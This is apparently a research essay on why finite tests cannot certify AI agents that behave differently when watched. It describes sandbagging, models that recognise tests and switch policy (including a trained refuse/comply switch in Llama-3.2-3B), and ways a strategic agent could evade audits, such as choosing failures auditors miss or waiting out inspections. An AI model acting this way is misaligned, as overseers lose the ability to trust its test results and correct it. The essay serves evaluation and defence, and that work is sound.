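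In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu and colleagues state that "the model is fixed throughout evaluation". Their proof first shows that the reweighted average loss from the common pool equals the average loss in each environment, assuming that an input has the same expected loss wherever it occurs. But version D's expected loss on a given request might be 0 in the pool and 1 in use. The remaining steps, which control random error, still hold, so the evaluator gets a precise estimate of the reweighted pool loss, which can differ from the loss in use.

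The evaluator could make "this is a test" part of the input, and version D would then be a single fixed model that responds to that feature. But the theorem also requires the pool to give nonzero probability to every input that can occur in the environment, and a pool containing only recognisable tests does not. The theorem would then not apply, which is better than having a false guarantee.

| Method | Stated premise about the subject | Unstated premise for applying the result to use |
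| --- | --- | --- |
| PCML | Its response depends only on the starting state and the intent | It acts in use as it did in the simulator |
| L* | Every answer is correct, and the same inputs always give the same answer | It would give the same answers outside a test |
| ProbGuard | One Markov chain over the chosen states governs it | The same chain governs it after deployment |
| Wu and colleagues' protocol | It stays fixed throughout evaluation | It responds to the same input in the same way afterwards |

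Some of these omissions are easy to understand. L* was designed to learn a formal language, a mathematical object that cannot notice a test. The premise of a cooperative subject becomes necessary only when someone replaces the language with an AI system. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, wrote about agents at work. Their discussion of threats to validity covers the Markov assumption, random variation and the small number of traces, but not the possibility that an agent behaves differently once deployed.

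### Defeat devices in diesel cars

Diesel cars are the best-known example of systems that behaved differently under test. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2023) recounts how manufacturers equipped millions of them with illegal emission software over more than ten years. When the scandal surfaced, the European Union used a single official test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), in which a car follows a fixed 20-minute speed profile on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The test conditions were so precisely defined that engineers could easily write software that recognised them and reduced exhaust cleaning everywhere else.

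Such a *defeat device* follows a rule and has no aims of its own. People at the manufacturer intended the deception. So even a machine with no aims can behave differently when it is observed.

In *Is your software on dope?*, D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017) developed a formal theory of such cases. They call software *doped* if its manufacturer has hidden a function in it that favours some party against the interest of the user or of society. Other examples include printers that reject compatible ink cartridges from other brands, and phones that run faster when they detect a benchmark. D'Argenio and colleagues base their formal definitions on behaviour alone because intention is hard to establish. For example, an update that disabled iPhones after unofficial repairs looked deliberate at first but turned out to be a mistake.

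Their simplest definition compares two runs of a program S with the same input i but different parameters p and p′. The program is *clean* if

S(p)(i) = S(p′)(i)

for all parameters of interest and all standard inputs. For a printer, i is the document and p is the brand of a compatible cartridge. For the purchasing agent, one can let i be the request and let p be either "test" or "use". The equation then expresses observation-independence.

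Observation-independence is a property of pairs of runs, which computer scientists call a *hyperproperty*. A tester can find a violation of "no payment without approval" in one run. Finding a violation of observation-independence requires comparing runs, because any single run is compatible with it, whether or not the agent obtains approval in that run.

The simple definition does not catch a defeat device if the standard inputs are the official test conditions, since the software behaves properly under all of them. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore also compare standard inputs with nearby ones. A program is *robustly clean* if, whenever an input lies within a distance κᵢ of a standard input, the outputs differ by at most κₒ. (For a program with several possible outputs, each output of one run needs a counterpart within that distance in the other.)

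They illustrate this with an invented engine whose throttle ranges from 0 to 2, while the official test covers only settings up to 1. The honest version emits half the throttle setting in nitrogen oxides (NOx). The doped version does the same up to 1, but above that it emits half the square of the setting. With κᵢ = 2 and κₒ = 1, the honest engine passes because its emissions range from 0 to 1, so no two outputs differ by more than κₒ. The doped engine fails because it emits 0.5 at setting 1 and 2 at setting 2, a difference of 1.5.

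A stricter definition lets the permitted difference in output grow with the difference in input. If outputs may differ by at most half as much as inputs, testing at settings 1 and 1.5 is enough to expose the doped engine. Its emissions differ by 0.625, more than the permitted 0.25. This pair would have passed with the fixed tolerance of 1.

### Testing real cars

*Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns, 2019) turned the theory into a test that needs no access to the software. The tester drives the official cycle on a dynamometer and records the NOx per kilometre, then drives a slightly different cycle and checks whether the emissions stay within the agreed tolerance. The official cycle, the measures of difference between cycles and between emissions, and the tolerance for each form a *contract*, which a regulator could set or a manufacturer could publish.

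A robustly clean car passes every such test, so a failure shows that the car violates the contract. Passing does not prove that the car is clean, even if the tester could run every test. Where a system has several possible responses, cleanness also requires it to keep all its normal responses, within the tolerance, on the altered cycle. Each test produces only one run, but checking this requirement means comparing all possible runs at once.

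*Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020) found "clear indications of software doping" in experiments with a real car. One altered test cycle only reordered some segments in the urban part of the NEDC, so the car did much the same driving, but its NOx emissions rose. The researchers considered a physical explanation very unlikely and thought the cleaning system was very likely optimised specifically for the NEDC.

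This is strong evidence that the official result did not hold for similar driving, although it does not establish anyone's intention. How strong it is depends on how well the two drives match. Harder acceleration can also raise the emissions of a car that has not been rigged to pass the test, so the researchers recommend leaving out cycles for which physics could explain a drastic increase. Human drivers also deviate from the planned speed and timing, so the paper proposes definitions that tolerate small shifts in both.

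The 2019 method did not specify which altered cycles to choose. Biewer and colleagues later added a search for inputs likely to reveal a violation. They apply the same idea to fairness in AI systems that assess people. In their invented example, a university uses software to score applicants for a doctoral programme, and a monitor looks for applicants with similar records but very different scores.

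### The tester has to know which cue to vary

Reordering the segments exposed the car because its emissions depended on the driving profile. But both drives took place on a dynamometer. Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns list lateral acceleration as a possible sensor input, and a car experiences this when it turns a corner but not when it runs on rollers. A defeat device that used this signal to recognise the test would clean the exhaust properly whatever the order of the segments.

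Testers of the purchasing agent have the same problem. Suppose version D recognises the test server by its name. A tester who suspects this can send the same request from two servers, one with the usual test name and one with an ordinary name. If D always skips approval when it sees no sign of a test, one pair of requests exposes it. If D skips approval in only 10% of such cases, the tester needs 29 requests under the ordinary name for a 95% chance of seeing at least one unapproved payment.

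But D may also recognise tests by their neatly numbered invoices and get approval if it sees either sign. Changing only the server name then makes no difference to D's behaviour, because D still recognises the test from the invoice numbers. Changing only the invoice numbers fails for the same reason, so the tester would have to remove both signs at once. More generally, a pair of runs can expose this kind of agent only if one run is free of every sign the agent uses, including those the tester has not thought of.

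When a program has several possible outputs, D'Argenio and colleagues compare the sets of outputs, not their frequencies. An agent that randomly skips approval on 1% of requests in tests and 90% in use can produce the same set of outputs in both settings, so it would count as clean. To detect the difference, a tester has to compare frequencies, which takes many runs in each setting.

Testers have less control over hosted systems. *Facets of Software Doping* (Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2018) notes that users have little or no control over software that runs remotely, for example in the cloud. A company that rents its agent can change the wording of a request or the name of its own server, but it may not be able to change the account information available to the provider's systems.

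Testers can avoid artificial signs of a test by measuring the system in ordinary use, for example by driving a car on public roads. But traffic, weather and hills also vary there, which makes it harder to attribute a rise in emissions to the software. Similarly, a company can audit real payments, but the real requests may differ from the test requests in ways that explain the agent's behaviour even if it doesn't recognise tests.

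## When the subject responds strategically

A defeat device only has to detect that a test is under way. An AI agent might also consider what the tester will do with its answer. If it expects the company to restrict any agent that can split orders to get past the bank's limit, it has a reason to fail when a tester asks it to split one. Such a subject is *strategically inconsistent*, meaning that its responses depend on what it expects the observer to do with them. Learning theory's results on corrupted data and lying informants, which long predate today's language models, limit what a tester can learn from such a subject.

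### How much corruption a learner can tolerate

In 1985, Valiant extended his theory to examples that may be false. With a fixed probability β, an adversary replaces an example with one of its own choosing. The adversary knows the true rule, the distribution and the current state of the learner, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that for nearly every class of rules, learning with an error below ε is possible only if

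β < ε/(1 + ε).

For ε = 1%, the limit is about 0.99%.

For example, suppose 1% of the requests the purchasing agent receives come from suppliers, and an analyst wants to learn from a list of past requests whether the agent skips approval for these. Of the list's 10,100 entries, 10,000 are genuine, including 100 supplier requests. The other 100 are forged supplier requests that show the opposite outcome. The analyst therefore sees 100 supplier requests with approval and 100 without, and would see the same if the agent's true rule were the reverse. Whichever rule the analyst chooses, in one of the two cases it is wrong for every supplier request, which is 1% of all requests. The forged share is 100 in 10,100, which is exactly ε/(1 + ε) for ε = 1%. A longer list does not help, because the number of forgeries grows with it.

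Random mistakes do far less damage than adversarial ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient learners can reach any accuracy despite random mislabelling, as long as the rate stays clearly below 50%. Under adversarial noise, the noise rate is essentially a lower bound on the error, though a learner can get fairly close to it. Kearns and Li show that if the noise rate β is below ε/4, a rule that disagrees with as few examples as possible in a large enough sample will probably have an error below ε.

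The tolerance is much smaller if the learner learns from only one kind of example, such as successes. For rules that require several yes-or-no facts to hold at once, the limit is then ε/(n − 1), where n is the number of facts the rule might mention. With 21 facts and ε = 1%, that is 0.05%. Stern and Juba's safe learner infers requirements of this form from successful plans alone. A single forged record of a payment without approval would make it drop approval from the requirements for paying.

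In these models, somebody tampers with the data. Version D's records are misleading without any tampering. They correctly show what D did on the test server, but they are all wrong as examples of what D does in use, so β is 100%. If the testers instead hid their requests among real ones so well that D recognised only 0.5% of them, the analyst could learn D's behaviour in use with an error of just over 2%. Those errors could still include every supplier request.

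### Lies in answer to membership queries

Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, studied the corresponding problem for algorithms such as L*. They were motivated by a case of honest confusion. Two other researchers had tried to train a neural network to read handwritten digits by asking people about borderline images, such as a blur halfway between a 5 and a 7, but the answers were too inconsistent to use.

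In the harshest version of their model, an adversary picks a finite set of input sequences and gives the wrong answer on each of them. The answers never change, so repeating a question does not help. A number L limits the size of the set, counting both the sequences and their total length. Finite automata remain learnable under these conditions, in time that grows only polynomially with L and the usual quantities. The method builds on an ordinary learner such as L*:

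1. Run the learner as usual and record every answer.
2. Compare each counterexample from an equivalence query with the recorded answers. Counterexamples are always truthful in this model, so any answer that contradicts one was a lie.
3. After finding a lie, start the learner again but keep all the counterexamples. Look up those sequences from now on instead of asking about them.

Each restart eliminates at least one lie, so there are at most L restarts. The learner also cannot run forever between restarts, because the subject's answers, including the lies, are the correct answers for some other automaton that is not much larger. If the learner arrives at that automaton, the next equivalence query exposes a lie.

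All this depends on truthful equivalence queries. In black-box checking, the tester replaces those queries with further tests of the same subject. An agent that hides its third-request flaw in one test can hide it in the next, and L* then produces an automaton that matches the false answers. Real incidents could provide truthful counterexamples. If the bank discovers an unapproved payment, the company can add that sequence to its list and start again, but each such correction requires a real unapproved payment to happen first. The theorem does not cover version D, because D's test answers are wrong about infinitely many sequences.

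A subject that declines to answer hinders the learner less than one that lies. Angluin and colleagues show this with a class of rules they construct. In one instance, with 16 facts of which exactly four are true, the learner needs at most 32 queries if the subject may say "I don't know" to a few questions, but a subject that may lie about a few can force it to make at least 1,819.

### When both sides try to predict each other

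That model fixes the lies in advance, but a strategic subject can change its answers as it learns about the tester. Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that in some games, rational players cannot learn to predict each other from their past actions.

Their example is a daily game in which players A and B each lay down a penny, heads or tails up. If the pennies match, B buys A a treat. Otherwise, A buys B one. The treat depends on the combination (an ice cream cone for two heads, a milkshake for two tails), and neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

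Suppose A expects B to play tails, and so plays tails for certain. If B predicts well, she expects this and plays heads, so A was wrong. Both predictions can be right only if at least one player intends to choose at random. But a rational player chooses at random only when, given her prediction, both options are worth exactly the same to her. Her prediction follows from her initial beliefs and the game so far, so it can take only finitely many values on any day. Her tastes can lie anywhere within a range, so the probability of an exact tie is zero. Therefore, on every day, at least one player predicts badly.

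This simple argument applies to players who think only about the current day. The theorem also covers players who plan ahead, whatever learning rule they use. According to the published version, the predicted probability of some action differs substantially from the true one a positive fraction of the time, however much data accumulates.

Audits of the purchasing agent could have the same structure. The company does best if it audits on days when the agent skips approval, and the agent does best if it skips approval on days without an audit. If the company uses its predictions to schedule audits, the agent sees the audits and adjusts its behaviour. PCML's convergence theorem assumes that response probabilities stay the same while the tester learns them, but here they depend on how the company used its last estimate.

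The impossibility applies to players who act on their predictions. Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may still find stable averages. In matching pennies, if both players respond to the frequencies of each other's past choices, the long-run frequencies settle at an equilibrium. So an insurer that watched both the company and the agent might learn that the agent skips approval on 30% of days, without being able to say which days.

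Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that players learn to predict each other if each gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other actually follows. This condition resembles PCML's requirement that the vocabulary can express the true model, and it is hard to meet. Suppose each player assumes that the other chooses heads or tails by tossing a biased coin. The best response is almost always to pick one side outright, so neither player tosses a coin and both assumptions are false.

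### Two policies with the same test results

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies this kind of reasoning to tests of language models. The question is whether test results can identify a subject's policy, meaning the rule that gives its response probabilities in every situation. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes the subject in only a finite set of interaction histories.
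- The possible policies include some that respond to a signal z, which is any information available to the subject that correlates with being tested.
- Two of the possible policies agree on every history in the evaluation and differ on others.

No test confined to those histories can distinguish the two policies, because both produce the same distribution of records, as versions A and D did on the test server.

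The result is conditional because the third assumption is that the pair of policies exists. The theorem does not show that developers ever produce such a pair. It also does not rule out that evaluators could exclude one of the two policies on other grounds, such as a known limit on the number of states or evidence from the weights. Santos-Grueiro does not present it as a universal impossibility result.

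Much of this result follows from finite testing alone, since the proof also works for two policies that ignore z. Moore showed in 1956 that some other machine always passes the same finite set of tests. Finite testing therefore can't establish with certainty which policy a subject follows, but it can support statistical claims. For example, a random sample of real requests still gives a valid limit on version C's failure rate. The signal z matters because it can invalidate those statistical claims too. Two policies may respond identically to a request when z indicates a test, but differently to the same request in use. Even testing every possible request would then not distinguish them.

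In one simulation, two agents had similar failure rates in testing but very different ones in use. Each had to cross a grid with deadly lava tiles. Guardrails always marked the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in use. One agent avoided lava everywhere, while the other took risky shortcuts when it saw few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes, the first failed in 0.009% of cases and the second in 0.008%. In use, the first failed in 0.024% of cases and the second in 48.4%.

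Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on such switching. A subject can distinguish tests from use only through what it observes. Let I be the mutual information between the signal and the setting, measured in nats, with tests and real use equally likely. The total variation distance between the subject's behaviour in tests and in use is then at most

√(2I).

To keep the difference within one percentage point, *I* must be no more than 0.00005. By a similar argument, the difference stays within one point if no detector, given equal numbers of test runs and real runs, could correctly label more than 50.5% of them.

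Unlike test results, this gives a tester some information about g, the difference between a subject's responses in tests and in use. It depends on how closely the tests resemble real use and does not require the subject to be honest. But it refers to the best possible detector, and the tester knows only how well the detectors tried so far have done. A more capable subject may notice signs of testing that all of them missed.

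### Evidence from language models

*Evaluation awareness* can mean that a model recognises tests or that it behaves differently because of them. Santos-Grueiro uses the second meaning, the one that threatens a guarantee. *Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance, usually to hide an ability.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence on deception by language models. One early case is OpenAI's 2023 report that GPT-4 falsely claimed to have a vision impairment to get a person's help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out machines. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues described "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviours that persisted through safety training.

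Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models can sandbag, or strategically underperform, on tests of dangerous capabilities while still doing well on other tests (recounted in Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025, *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*). Tice and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to a sandbagging model's weights can raise its score. Such a rise is a useful warning sign, but checking for it requires access to the weights. Their models sandbagged because of prompts or training designed to make them do so, so the results show that models can hide abilities, but not how often they would do so without such prompts or training.

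A 2025 study by Fan and colleagues comes closer to version D. According to Shi and colleagues, it found that leading models spontaneously changed their behaviour when they recognised a test. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, recognised tests 16% more often, and larger models changed their behaviour considerably more.

Santos-Grueiro deliberately trained a switch like version D's into Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The training data paired each user prompt with two introductory instructions, one for evaluation and one for deployment. The model learned to answer with the label "refuse" after the first and "comply" after the second. Training took a few hundred steps on a single graphics card. On new prompts with the same introductory instructions, the model chose the intended label every time.

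The switch was fragile, however. When the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. Santos-Grueiro interprets the drop of 84 percentage points as a "policy risk gap", but most of it came from outputs that contained neither label. After reworded evaluation instructions, the model answered "refuse" 458 times out of 1,440 and never "comply". After reworded deployment instructions, it answered "refuse" 501 times and "comply" once. So the model had learned to react to particular wording, not to the idea of a test. A tester who reworded the deployment instructions would almost never have seen the second policy, and might have concluded that the model didn't have one.

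*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes sandbagging and situational awareness in a broader risk score. Across 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the score correlated at 0.84 with the failure rate in 400 simulated cases. A model failed a case if it completed a harmful task without the monitor noticing. The correlation is encouraging for predicting one set of tests from another, but the simulated cases are tests too. A model that recognised both sets as tests and behaved well in both would get a low risk score and a low failure rate, however it behaved in use.

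### Can a tester detect sandbagging from scores alone?

Dyer and colleagues model the subject's incentives as a survival bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs and the game ends early if the running total crosses a limit. Their agent faces 50 test questions, and each response is scored from 0 (totally safe) to 90 (extremely dangerous). The agent is misaligned, so it prefers high scores. If its total reaches a threshold h*, the evaluators shut it down or retrain it, and it loses everything it has gained. If its total stays below h*, it is deployed for T′ further steps without supervision.

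For each question, the agent can choose among five ways of responding, whose average scores are 78.4, 54.9, 53, 25 and 2.4. The value of a choice is what the agent can expect to gain during the rest of the test, plus

(probability of passing) · T′ · 78.4.

If T′ is 100, passing is worth 7,840 points. Suppose the threshold is 200 and the agent has 150 points before the last question. The most dangerous response keeps its score below 200 only 10% of the time, and the mildest does so 97% of the time. After subtracting the expected loss of the 150 points, the most dangerous response is worth about 650 points and the mildest about 7,600. The agent therefore gives the mildest response, even though it likes that one least. This behaviour follows entirely from the agent's preferences and the rules of the evaluation, without anyone having programmed it to deceive.

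The proposed statistical test compares two explanations for a series of scores. Either the agent is following the best sandbagging strategy, or it is incapable and always gives the mildest response. The tester calculates how probable the scores are under each explanation and divides the second probability by the first, so a high ratio supports incapability. When both explanations specify the probabilities completely, no other test offers a better trade-off between mistaking sandbagging for incapability and mistaking incapability for sandbagging.

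Dyer and colleagues simulated 10,000 series of scores for each explanation. With a threshold of 500, the test separated the explanations almost perfectly, even when passing would give the agent 10²⁰⁰ steps of freedom. At that threshold, a sandbagging agent can give several dangerous responses and still pass, while an incapable one rarely gives any. With a threshold of 100 and T′ = 100, the test was almost useless, because the sandbagging agent has to hold back from the start and its scores resemble those of an incapable one.

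A strict safety threshold can therefore make sandbagging harder to detect. A threshold of 100 would also be impractical. With the response probabilities in the paper, an agent that always gives the mildest response still reaches 100 points about 55% of the time, so the evaluators would reject most incapable agents too. Since the agent's strategy depends on what it believes the threshold is, Dyer and colleagues suggest hiding how strict the evaluation is and how much freedom the agent would have after passing.

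The test has not yet been tried on a real model, and the tester must know the agent's possible responses, their score distributions and the agent's beliefs about the rules. An agent of moderate ability fits neither explanation, but the ratio would still favour one of them. Dyer and colleagues also acknowledge that an advanced agent might realise that the optimal strategy would reveal that it is sandbagging, and sandbag in another way.

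### Strategy, fragility and incompetence

Inconsistent behaviour is not always strategic. Shi and colleagues give the example of a model's claim that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may produce the same sentence because it lacks the facts and generates something plausible, because it learned in training that people reward agreement, or because it is trying to keep the user engaged. Shi and colleagues call a deception strategic only if there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and selects its output for that reason.

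If the purchasing agent gets approval in every test but skips it on some real requests, the cause may be mundane. The approval tool may respond instantly on the test server and time out on the real one. Test requests may be short, while real ones have long attachments that distract the agent from its instructions. Santos-Grueiro's grid example also describes such an agent, which needs the guardrails to find its way and fails without them.

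Remarks in a model's written reasoning do not establish whether recognising a test changes its behaviour. Suppose the agent writes "this looks like a test" in 60% of test runs and gets approval in all of those runs. If it also gets approval in all of the other 40%, the results give no sign that the remark made a difference. If it gets approval less often in the other 40%, the reason may be that tidy, artificial requests are easier both to recognise as tests and to handle correctly. A model's written reasoning also does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that it failed to recognise the test.

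An experiment can separate some of these explanations. The tester could take a set of identical requests and add a notice to a random half of them saying that a test is in progress. The requests are then equally difficult with and without the notice, so if approval rates differ by more than chance would explain, the notice affects behaviour. If there is no difference, the agent may have disbelieved the notice or recognised all the requests as tests anyway.

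Shi and colleagues also recommend comparing behaviour under different incentives. Suppose the agent splits an order in 40 of 100 attempts, but in none of 100 after reading that the company restricts agents with this ability. Incompetence can't explain the difference, but obedience might, because the agent could have read the notice as a request not to split orders.

The cause doesn't affect a limit on the failure rate in use, but it matters when the company tries to fix the problem. If the agent is fragile, more realistic tests will show its real failure rate, and better training may lower it. If the agent is strategic, it may respond to more realistic tests by looking for subtler signs that it is being tested, and to training by learning what its trainers check.

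## Guarantees that do not need cooperation

A guarantee can hold without the subject's cooperation if it rests on the observer's own randomness or on a check whose result the subject cannot influence. Such a guarantee does not depend on the subject trying its best, telling the truth or behaving as if unwatched. Version D can prepare for any test it recognises, but it cannot influence a random draw that the company makes after D has acted, or make a forged signature pass a bank's cryptographic check.

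### Inspecting real payments at random

Suppose the agent has handled 10 million real requests. A random number generator picks 3,000 of them, and an auditor compares each with the bank's records. If the agent handled all 3,000 correctly, the formula for a clean test record gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate across the 10 million, with 95% confidence.

The formula is the same as for tests, but it needs weaker assumptions. The 10 million responses have already been given, so they form a fixed list. If K of the N responses are failures, the chance that n random draws miss all of them is at most (1 − K/N)ⁿ. This holds however the list was produced, even if the agent changed halfway through, reacted to the sender, or dealt with a fraudster who chose the requests. The sampling protocol in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* requires the model to stay fixed during the evaluation,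 but this bound does not, because the responses being sampled are already fixed.

Version D never receives a test that it could recognise. If it skips approval on every real request, the first inspection shows this. If it skips approval on one request in 100, the chance that 3,000 inspections all miss it is less than one in a trillion.

The company has to draw the sample for inspection after the agent responds, and the draw has to be unpredictable. If the company marks requests for inspection in advance, or inspects every thousandth one, the agent may be able to behave well on only those requests. A random draw also avoids the guessing game that Foster and Young describe, because the company no longer schedules audits by predicting what the agent will do. An agent that knows about the inspections may skip approval less often, but its failure rate is then actually lower while the change in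 behaviour lasts.

A limit of 0.1% still allows 10,000 unapproved payments among the 10 million. The auditors would have to inspect about 2.4 million requests to support a limit of ten. If there is only one failure, 3,000 inspections have a 0.03% chance of finding it, and by then the money has gone. Random inspection therefore suits harms the company can absorb, but it cannot protect against a failure that is catastrophic the first time.

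The company can at least give large payments more weight by sampling payments in proportion to their value. A million-dollar payment is then 100,000 times as likely to be drawn as a ten-dollar one, and 3,000 draws with no unapproved payments limit the share of *money* paid without approval to 0.1%.

Auditors also have to recognise the failures they see. If they notice only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%. That correction works for careless mistakes, but a strategic agent could choose failures that auditors never notice, and then no correction is large enough. For example, it could add a contract clause that quietly favours a supplier, which is harder to recognise than an unapproved payment.

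The records must also be complete. The company should sample from the bank's list of payments rather than the agent's log, because a payment missing from the list it uses can never be sampled. The limit applies only to the period sampled. It can stop holding if the agent is updated the next day, or if the agent waits for the inspections to stop and then changes its behaviour.

### Checking a model from an untrusted supplier

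A vendor might offer the company a ready-made behavioural model and claim that no other model of the same type would predict much better. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) studies whether a buyer can check such a claim with less data than it would take to learn the model. It treats the sale as an *interactive proof*, in which a powerful but untrusted prover (the vendor) tries to convince a weaker verifier (the buyer). The verifier can draw its own samples from the distribution in question, and at the end it either accepts a model or rejects the interaction.

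A class of rules H is *PAC verifiable* if there are an honest prover and a verifier that meet two conditions:

- Completeness: after talking to the honest prover, the verifier accepts a rule with probability at least 1 − δ, and the rule's error is at most ε above that of the best rule in H.
- Soundness: whatever the prover does, and however much computing power it has, the verifier accepts a worse rule with probability at most δ.

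So in this field the two words describe a verifier's decisions, not the transitions in a model.

Estimating the error of the offered rule to within ε takes only on the order of 1/ε² samples, however complicated H is. This estimate is enough if the buyer knows that some rule in H is almost perfect. Otherwise, an error of 15% could be excellent or poor, depending on how well the other rules in H would do.

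The vendor can settle this with what Goldwasser and colleagues call a certificate of loss. Suppose each rule in H predicts that the agent gets approval for orders of at least t dollars and skips it for smaller ones. The vendor offers t = 1,000, which mispredicts 30% of orders. To show that no other cutoff is much better, the vendor points to two groups. The first is orders below $1,000 that got approval, and the second is orders of $1,000 or more that did not. Each makes up 15% of all orders. Any cutoff that correctly predicts even one order in the first group must be below $1,000, so it mispredicts every order in the second. Every cutoff therefore mispredicts at least 15% of orders, and the vendor's error is at most twice the best possible. The buyer only has to confirm the two percentages on its own sample.

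For rules that combine d such cutoffs, the verifier needs on the order of √d samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to be sure that the error is at most twice the best possible plus ε. Learning a rule that good without a prover takes on the order of d samples. With 10,000 cutoffs, verifying takes roughly 100 samples and learning takes roughly 10,000, ignoring constants.

Another of their protocols lets the verifier use data that is easier to get than the learner's. It covers functions that are weighted sums of a few parities, a class that includes small decision trees, with inputs drawn uniformly. Learning such functions seems to require membership queries, which ask for the function's value at chosen inputs, but the verifier has only random examples. It therefore asks the prover to make the queries, and mixes in some whose answers it already knows from its own examples. If the prover cannot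 tell which these are, it risks being caught whenever it lies.

Interaction does not always reduce the amount of data needed. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class of rules for which verification takes about as many samples as learning.

These protocols all work even if the prover lies, but only if the verifier's own data is correct. If the buyer's samples record what version D did on the test server, a valid proof shows that the model describes D under test. The buyer would need samples from real use to learn more. Even then, PAC verification only bounds an average error, so it cannot establish that the agent never pays without approval.

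### Answers that come with a proof

High average accuracy does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) therefore train models to prove each answer to a verification algorithm that people have written and analysed. They tried this with a model that computes greatest common divisors.

A verifier can check a model's answer for a greatest common divisor without knowing how the model found it, because a short proof can accompany the answer. Suppose a model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, along with the equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left-hand side, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The verifier checks the equation and confirms that 6 divides both numbers.

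The general definition separates two guarantees. The verifier's soundness error s is an upper limit on the probability that it accepts a wrong answer, for any input and any model. The model's verifiability β is the probability that it convinces the verifier on an input drawn from a given distribution. A model with β = 98% and s = 1% is right at least 97% of the time on that distribution.

Only β depends on how the model behaves. A model like version D might prove 98% of its answers in tests and none in use. Its users would lose the service they had paid for, but the verifier would still reject nearly all wrong answers. The remaining harm is mostly a lack of answers, which users can see.

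Such a proof requires someone to define a correct answer exactly and write an efficient verifier for it. Nobody can do this for a question such as whether a supplier's offer is reasonable. If several answers are correct, the model can also choose among them. An agent asked for any supplier that meets ten listed conditions could always pick the one that suits its own aims.

The guarantee is weaker when a person does the checking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, whereas a human reviewer may make mistakes. A subject that knows which mistakes reviewers tend to make could exploit them.

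### Proofs too long for anyone to read

Proof-checking software does most of the work that a human reviewer would otherwise do. It checks a formal proof line by line and accepts it only if every step follows from the permitted rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or why.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026), which would take a reviewer almost six years to read at one line per second. Nobody has to read them or assume that Claude was trying to help, because a proof checker would reject an invalid proof.

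According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 places where automated tests normally feed inputs into the libraries. They establish that the compiled programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, on all the specified inputs under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so they cannot be tested one by one. The proofs can cover them all because they start from the program's code, which a black-box tester does not have.

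These guarantees apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. If the real machine differs from that model, they may not carry over. A program that never crashes can still return a wrong result. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to write, the bottleneck moves to the specification and the choice of model and assumptions. It discusses a case in which a Claude model translated a software toolkit's code into formal language and found real bugs, leading to 16 proposed fixes. The paper considers this an excellent way to find bugs, but not yet a way to establish whether the code is correct.

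This problem is larger for some claims than for others. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of machine-checked proof in 11 days. The theorem fits on one line, so mathematicians can easily compare the formal statement with what they mean by it. A statement about a program, a processor and an operating system is much harder to compare with what its users want. An untrusted author should therefore not write the specification unsupervised, because it could choose a weak one and give a valid proof that the system meets it.

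Nor do these proofs certify Claude. They cover the libraries, and a strategic model could write a valid proof today and misbehave tomorrow.

### Checks on actions

The company can also check the agent's actions. Suppose a separate payment program releases money only if an order carries a manager's digital signature, and the agent has no other way to reach the money. Versions A, B, C and D can all request an unapproved payment, but none of them can make one, so the company does not need to know which version it has.

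For model checking, the company can now use a model in which the agent may do anything at any time and only the payment program restricts what happens next. This model over-approximates every possible agent, and nobody had to learn it from tests. If no path in it leads to an unapproved payment, no request can result in one. The impossibility results about black-box testing do not apply here, because the argument depends on the payment program, whose code the company can read and perhaps prove correct.

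The specification then has to cover much more than "no payment without approval". The manager's signature must apply to a particular payee, amount and order, or the agent could obtain approval for $100 and change the figure to $100,000. Each signature must work only once. Spending limits must apply to totals over time, or the agent could split a large order into small ones. The agent must not have access to the signing key or be able to change the list of managers. The rule must cover every way money can leave the company, including credit cards, refunds and standing orders.

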